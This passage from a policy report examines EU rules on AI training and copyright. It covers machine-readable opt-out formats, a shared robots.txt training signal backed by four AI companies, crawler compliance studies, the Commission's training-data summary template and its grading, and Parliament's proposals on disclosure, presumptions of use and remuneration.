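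An opt-out has to be inside the file to follow the work. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has developed a way to attach signed statements to an image or recording, including one that refuses AI training. A photographer's refusal can then stay with a picture when it is copied from her own site to a magazine's. However, a screenshot loses the statement, and many platforms remove such metadata when users upload pictures. Plain text cannot carry it. The opt-out formats fail in opposite circumstances, so a careful rightsholder has to use several at once.

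### The Commission's attempt to agree a list

The Code's phrase "generally agreed" means that someone has to organise an agreement. CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports that the Commission consulted on possible protocols from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, after extending the deadline. The EU's intellectual property office supported the process. According to the consultation text on IE-Forum, a Dutch legal website, the Commission asked how feasible and widespread each format was. Workshops would then discuss the protocols that signatories "and other providers" must respect, so the list of protocols could matter to Meta and xAI too.

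De Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, an article for the industry body CCIA, reports that participants disagreed at the first workshop in June 2026 and that the Commission then delayed the second. The Commission had seven candidates, and De Champris thinks none is fit for purpose. He singles out TDMRep and CAWG, which he believes the Commission favours. French publishers developed TDMRep in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium, so it is not an official web standard. He also argues that people can alter labels inside files, that platforms routinely strip them, and that they cannot reliably show who owns a work.

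He is right about the labels, but a label that sometimes disappears can still bind a developer who receives it intact. His complaint about the process also has some merit, because the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops even though the rules would apply to their members. He also warns the Commission against imposing standards unilaterally, since it is only allowed to facilitate discussions. He would leave standards to bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt standard. That would suit CCIA's members, because robots.txt is the only format the Code firmly requires them to follow until a standards body or the workshops approve another.

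In a more neutral account, given in its reply to Parliament, the Commission describes a continuing effort to "identify and generally agree on" state-of-the-art solutions and calls effective opt-outs a crucial element of the policy behind the exception. It also acknowledges limitations in the existing protocols, which is one reason it is studying an EU register.

Rightsholders argued during the drafting of the Code that developers should honour every standardised format as it emerged. Pressure for a standard also comes from Creative Commons, the organisation behind the well-known open licences. Its October submission, *Key Issues* (2026), criticises the lack of an agreed standard and says that it is hard to determine a work's copyright status and to comply with the existing opt-out mechanisms. A small open-source project has more to gain from a single list than Google does, because it lacks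 the resources to support seven formats.

### A shared signal from four companies

While the Commission's talks were stalled, the largest developers chose a format themselves. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a proposal to the IETF, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would honour it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the example from Kelley's draft:

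```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a use, AI training, instead of a crawler as it normally would. The second line refuses that use for the whole site, and the third makes an exception for the press kit. A newspaper that writes these lines no longer needs to know what each company calls its crawler, which was the difficulty the Dutch publishers had in Amsterdam.

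The opt-out lines govern only what happens to pages after they are fetched, so a crawler that respects them may still fetch every page, as Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. Older rules do not count as a shared preference, so even the owner of a file that already bans all crawlers must add a group with the new name to state a preference on training under the new system.

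The companies differ in timing and scope:

| Company | Planned start | What the signal will cover |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training, with a separate control for chatbot retrieval |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training of Gemini and retrieval for Gemini's answers |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training |
| Anthropic | Work has begun, no date given | Training |

Google's version is the most awkward for publishers. It will treat the shared signal as a Google-Extended block unless the site has a separate rule for Google-Extended. That block also stops Gemini from looking up the site's pages to answer questions, which is called grounding. Sasson finds no way in Google's documentation to refuse training but allow grounding, as a newspaper might want to do so that Gemini can still cite it. The block does not affect the site's place in ordinary Google search results.

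Microsoft separates the two and lets sites refuse grounding page by page, but it will stop recognising its older opt-out tags, NoArchive and NoCache, on 1 March 2027. Once it detects either new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on every other page, so a publisher that converts its site gradually could lose existing protection. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to keep its existing crawler controls but doesn't explain which rule prevails if they conflict with the shared signal.

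Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, notes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that Kelley's draft has no official status at the IETF, where anyone can submit one. A working group there, set up partly because of the EU's Code, has been developing two other drafts for nearly two years. Cooper thinks the new signal may still become the standard in practice because of the companies behind it. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, calling this approach "the antithesis" of the standards process.

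Cooper also finds it notable that the draft offers no equivalent choice for search, even though Google and Microsoft run almost the entire search market. A simple way to accept search and refuse training would have been valuable. Most of the draft's backers have also left retrieval by chatbots outside the signal, although publishers increasingly worry about it more than about training. The signal is also not retroactive, so a newspaper that adds it in 2027 cannot withdraw its archive from models that companies have already trained.

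Meta has not committed to the signal. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with online publishers, called it "window dressing" because the four supporters have not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl. The Code has the same gap because the experts deleted its checks on other people's datasets.

OpenAI describes its support as voluntary, but EU law may require it. The Code does not clearly require signatories to follow the new lines, because the draft is not yet a version of the robots.txt standard. The Directive's test is wider, and it would be hard to argue that a reservation is not machine-readable when four of the largest developers have publicly undertaken to read it, particularly on Szpunar's approach. If a court agreed that the signal is machine-readable, every developer relying on the exception in the EU, including Meta,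 would have to respect it.

### How far crawlers obey

All of this depends on crawlers following robots.txt files, and measurements of whether they do are patchy. A low share of requests for robots.txt does not show that crawlers ignore it. Abu-Fadel reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days, and that only 0.15% were for robots.txt files. The data came from ScalePost, a company that tracked more than 50 publisher properties. That share amounts to 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 a day for each property. The standard allows a crawler to rely on a saved copy of the file for 24 hours, so a handful of requests a day could be enough for full compliance.

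Other studies measure whether crawlers follow the rules. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, found that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. TollBit profits from publishers' distrust of crawlers, and its figures cover both bots that collect training data and bots that fetch pages to answer users' questions. Researchers at Duke University, who have no such interest, tested different robots.txt rules on their institution's websites in 2025. Bots complied less often with stricter rules, and crawlers for AI search tools rarely checked the file.

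These findings suggest that Creative Commons exaggerates when it writes that there is "no respect" for robots.txt, but that crawlers ignore it often enough to matter. The findings probably understate the problem, because researchers can attribute a visit only if the crawler identifies itself. A company that wants to evade an opt-out can use a false name or pay someone else to collect the pages, and a website's owner cannot tell from its logs whether an article reached a training set that way.

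## Disclosing training data and paying for it

A newspaper that suspects a provider of training on its articles can consult one official document, the provider's training-data summary. Every summary must follow a template that the Commission published with an explanatory notice.

### What the template covers

The first part describes the training data as a whole. The provider marks which types of data it used, such as text, images, audio or video, and picks one of three size ranges for each. The ranges are very wide, and the middle one for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (the word fragments a model processes). The provider also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the date of its latest data.

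The second part lists the sources, and the level of detail depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets, such as Common Crawl | Name and link of each large one, general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has licences, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | Names of those already publicly known, general description of the rest |
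| Pages it crawled itself | Crawlers' names and behaviour, dates, kinds of website, list of top domains |
| User data | Which of its services supplied the data |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced the data |
| Anything else, such as books it scanned | A description in words |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public-dataset material of one type that the provider used. The European Commission explains in its notice that providers need to give little detail about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the licences. A publishing house is a party to the licences it sells, but its authors may never hear of them.

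In the third part, the provider explains how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. The summary covers every stage of training. It does not have to cover pages that a chatbot looks up to answer a question, unless the model also learns from them.

### Why a small publisher may learn nothing

A provider must list the top 10% of the domain names it crawled itself, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized providers list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. The wording could also mean the largest domains that together supplied 10% of the content, and MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported confusion over the rule's scope. Listing the top 10% of names fits the text better and produces a longer list.

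A large provider that scraped two million domains has to list the 200,000 that supplied the most text. A local newspaper with 4,000 online articles averaging 800 tokens each would supply 3.2 million tokens if the provider took every article. If the smallest domain on the list supplied five million tokens, the newspaper would not appear. The newspaper therefore could not tell from the list whether its site had been scraped. A small provider that scraped the same two million domains would have to list only 1,000 of them, or 0.05%.

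A much larger newspaper can be missing from the domain list too. The template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so the list excludes websites whose content the provider got only through that archive. If the provider says which edition it used, the newspaper can search that edition for its pages, but it won't know whether the provider filtered them out.

If its domain is missing from the list, the newspaper can also ask the provider directly. The Commission recommends that providers answer such requests, but they can refuse.

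### The argument over a full list

The creative-sector coalition that rejected the Commission's package in July 2025 said the template would not give enough transparency about most of the works used in training, and called on the Commission to revisit the package. The European Parliament later took up the demand for more detail. Its resolution of 10 March 2026, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, calls for an itemised list of every piece of protected content.

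The Commission replies that Article 53 requires only a "summary", which recital 107 says should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed. This is a sound reading of the current law, so requiring a full list would take new legislation.

Trade secrets are one objection to such legislation. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of the open-knowledge think tank Open Future, argues that properly completed summaries would reveal no meaningful secrets, because the main developers all train on much the same public web. This is plausible for a list of domains, but a list of every page a developer kept would let competitors work out a good deal about how it filters data, which may be worth protecting. Parliament's resolution is inconsistent on this point. A recital states that information about third-party content is not a trade secret, while paragraph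 12 asks for a balance with trade secrets and suggests giving the records to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO).

The cost of disclosure depends on what the list contains. A provider that crawls the web usually records the address of each page, so it could make those addresses searchable fairly cheaply. Identifying works and their owners is far harder, because one news page may contain a freelancer's article, an agency photograph and a quoted poem, and no public register lists their owners. If publishers could look up their own domains, the local newspaper could check whether its pages were collected, and the provider would not have to identify owners or expose the whole dataset to competitors.

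Open-knowledge groups also want more disclosure, but for broader reasons. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the template for replacing precise figures on the size and composition of datasets with broad ranges. It presents the summary as a tool for privacy, academic freedom, fair competition and protection against discrimination, as well as copyright. Warso and Keller would rather share the value of AI than keep adapting copyright law to it.

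Even a complete list of training data would have limits. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that disclosing a dataset's contents does not reveal the practices, standards and rationales behind it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares data transparency rules to nutrition labels and finds that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

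### What providers have published

Providers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that the leading developers had still published none. The number reached 39 by 7 August, days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin. AIAL's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, and AIAL believes that another 46 models need one. Meta and xAI, which both rejected the Code's copyright chapter, have published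 summaries for some models.

AIAL grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, from A+ to F. By its own reading of the law, small developers do best:

| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
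| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

These grades are evidence against the claim that the form is too much work for a small team. They are weaker evidence about small developers who scrape the open web. Pleias, a French start-up, is known for training on public-domain and openly licensed text, so it has little to hide.

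In August AIAL found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires the list. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which edition. So the local newspaper could not make even the limited checks the template should allow. AIAL also had trouble finding the summaries, some of which were several links away from the models' other documentation.

### What Parliament wants

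Parliament adopted its resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (ECSA, 2026). The resolution has no legal force, but the vote shows that a large majority of Parliament would support stricter rules.

Besides the itemised list, the European Parliament wants EUIPO to manage a register of opt-outs and support voluntary licensing in each sector. It asks the Commission to examine payment for past use. It would also bar models from the EU market if their developers breached EU copyright standards during training abroad. Its position on training is more moderate than that of many creators' groups, because the "robust and functioning possibility to exclude" works that it calls for is still an opt-out.

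Parliament's proposals would give the press additional protections. Publishers have complained that they cannot keep their articles out of Google's AI-written search summaries without also dropping out of its search results. Parliament proposes requiring chatbots and similar services to get rightsholders' express consent for uses beyond training, such as retrieving an article to answer a question. It also asks the Commission to consider making AI companies compensate news outlets whose traffic and revenue they demonstrably divert.

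### Presuming that a work was used

A rightsholder who sues over training normally has to prove that the provider copied the work, but the provider holds most of the evidence. In Szpunar's view, Like Company failed to prove copying because nothing showed that Google had trained on its articles. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court would assume that the provider had used the work unless the provider proved otherwise.

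Parliament would apply the presumption to providers that have not fully met the transparency obligations in its resolution, and would make those that lose pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs. The obligations include the itemised list, which today's template does not require, so a provider could complete the template perfectly and still face the presumption.

French senators introduced a bill in December 2025 with a different trigger for the presumption. It would presume that a work had been used once some evidence made this plausible, such as a chatbot answer that closely resembled the work. This is easier to defend because the claimant must still bring some evidence.

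Neither version would establish infringement. If Article 4 covers training, a provider may use a freely accessible article whose owner has not opted out, so proof of use would not show infringement. The presumption would matter mainly for works from pirate sites and works with a valid opt-out. Biga therefore exaggerates when he groups it with compulsory licensing as a major barrier to data. It would still burden small developers who rely on other people's datasets and cannot easily prove what was not in them.

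### Requiring consent first

Many creators would prefer an opt-in, under which developers need permission before they train on a work. Biga objects that this would give too many owners a veto, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. He is right about the open web, since nobody could trace and ask the owners of billions of pages. The objection is weaker for recorded music or newspaper archives, because one label or publisher can license many works at once.

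In Biga's central scenario, keeping the opt-out rather than adopting an opt-in preserves €942 billion of potential additional EU output by 2035. Unrestricted mining would produce €1.2 trillion, €258 billion more than the opt-out. The study, which Meta funded, assumes that an opt-in would substantially slow AI development. A smaller slowdown would mean a smaller loss. Parliament did not ask for an opt-in for training, so the €942 billion is not an estimate of what its proposals would cost.

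In a 2024 study for CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, the consultancy PMP Strategy projected that music and audiovisual creators would lose €22 billion over five years, based on a forecast of how far AI output would replace human work. CISAC, which published the study, has as clear an interest in a high number as Meta does, because its members collect royalties for those creators. The forecast also includes competition from AI output that would continue even if every developer paid for its training data.

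### Does an opt-out give creators bargaining power?

An owner who can refuse permission should in theory be able to charge for it. Schrepel tests this by asking what each side can do if negotiations fail. He criticises Szpunar for calling publishers' position strong without citing any of the five competition authorities that have examined the market since 2020. None of them found that publishers can bargain, and the Commission opened an investigation into the same conduct eleven months before Szpunar's opinion.

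His point about Google's shared crawlers applies less to training, because a site can use Google-Extended to refuse training without leaving search. But most publishers have little bargaining power over training either. The local newspaper's 3.2 million tokens would make up about 0.00003% of a ten-trillion-token dataset, so the provider would hardly notice their absence. An opt-out lets the newspaper keep its articles out of future models, but it is unlikely to bring in any money.

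According to Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), licensing already happens between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders, and no licensing market could cover most of the content in training data. Parliament hopes voluntary collective licences will help smaller rightsholders. Negotiating together would give them more leverage, though a developer could still decline to buy a licence.

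### Who would receive the money

A right to remuneration would require AI providers to pay copyright owners for training on their works, without giving each owner a veto. Open Future proposes to organise these payments collectively, using EU copyright and market-access law. It notes that Mistral also called for a European content levy earlier this year. Mistral's support weakens the argument that any payment would hurt European developers most, since a levy on every provider selling in Europe would also fall on Mistral's American competitors. But Parliament rejects any scheme in which providers pay a flat rate for a global licence, and wants providers and copyright owners to negotiate a price that reflects the value of the works.

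Creative Commons would use a levy to finance a general fund for the open information ecosystem, without giving rightsholders a right to remuneration. Nobody would have to work out whose text trained which model, but a novelist whose books a developer used might receive nothing.

A scheme that pays individual authors may not give each of them much. Suppose providers earn €20 billion a year in the EU and pay a levy of 1%. That raises €200 million a year, or €25 for each of the roughly eight million people who, by Parliament's count, work in the cultural and creative sector. Actual shares would vary, but a collecting society would need to know which works providers used for training, and the training-data summaries do not include this information. Licence fees go first to whoever holds the rights, often a publisher or record label, and the author's share depends on the contract. EU law entitles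 authors to appropriate and proportionate remuneration when they license or transfer their rights, but claiming it can mean a dispute with their publisher.

A levy would probably be the least burdensome of these rules for small developers, especially if the smallest firms were exempt. The amount owed would rise with revenue, whereas a start-up that negotiates individual licences faces much the same legal work as Google with a far smaller budget.

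### Limits on compulsory payment

The Streamz case, about online platforms and streaming, suggests what form a right to remuneration would have to take. A Belgian law of 2022 gives authors and performers an unwaivable right to payment from these services, even after they have assigned their rights to a producer. Subsidiaries of Google, Spotify, Sony Music and other companies challenged the law. On 19 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised that EU law allows such a right in principle but limits its design (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026).

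In his view, creators must remain free to authorise use for free. The law must prevent double payment when the producer has already been paid for the same use, and the total payment must remain appropriate and proportionate. The law also must not stop one collecting society from licensing works for several countries at once. He accepts supervised negotiations between press publishers and online services, provided that publishers can refuse or license for free and either side can leave the talks.

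The opinion does not deal with AI training. If the Court follows it and later applies the same reasoning to training, a compulsory scheme would have to let people who publish under open licences decline payment. An EU-wide law would be safer than separate national schemes, which would be open to challenge under that reasoning if together they blocked cross-border licences. National schemes also face an obstacle in recital 17 of the Copyright Directive, which says that member states should not provide for compensation under the text and data mining exceptions, although the recital's reasoning concerns research.

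### What the Commission is considering

The European Commission has not committed to any of these proposals. In its reply to Parliament, it promised to explore new measures on licensing, enforcement and access to information, but neither accepted nor rejected the presumption.

It has made the most progress on the register of opt-outs and is finalising a feasibility study for it. The register would use digital fingerprints, which a computer calculates from the content of a work. A developer could compare these with its dataset and recognise a registered photograph wherever it had found the copy. A robots.txt file does not make this possible. Registration would have to remain optional, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, does not let countries make protection depend on formalities.

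A call for evidence in May 2026 drew 432 responses, according to the German Authors' Rights Initiative's *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright* (2026). The Commission then opened a targeted consultation on 29 September, with a deadline of 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The questionnaire, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has a separate section on licensing and enforcement for generative AI. A targeted legislative proposal could follow in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026), and would then need approval from Parliament and the member states.
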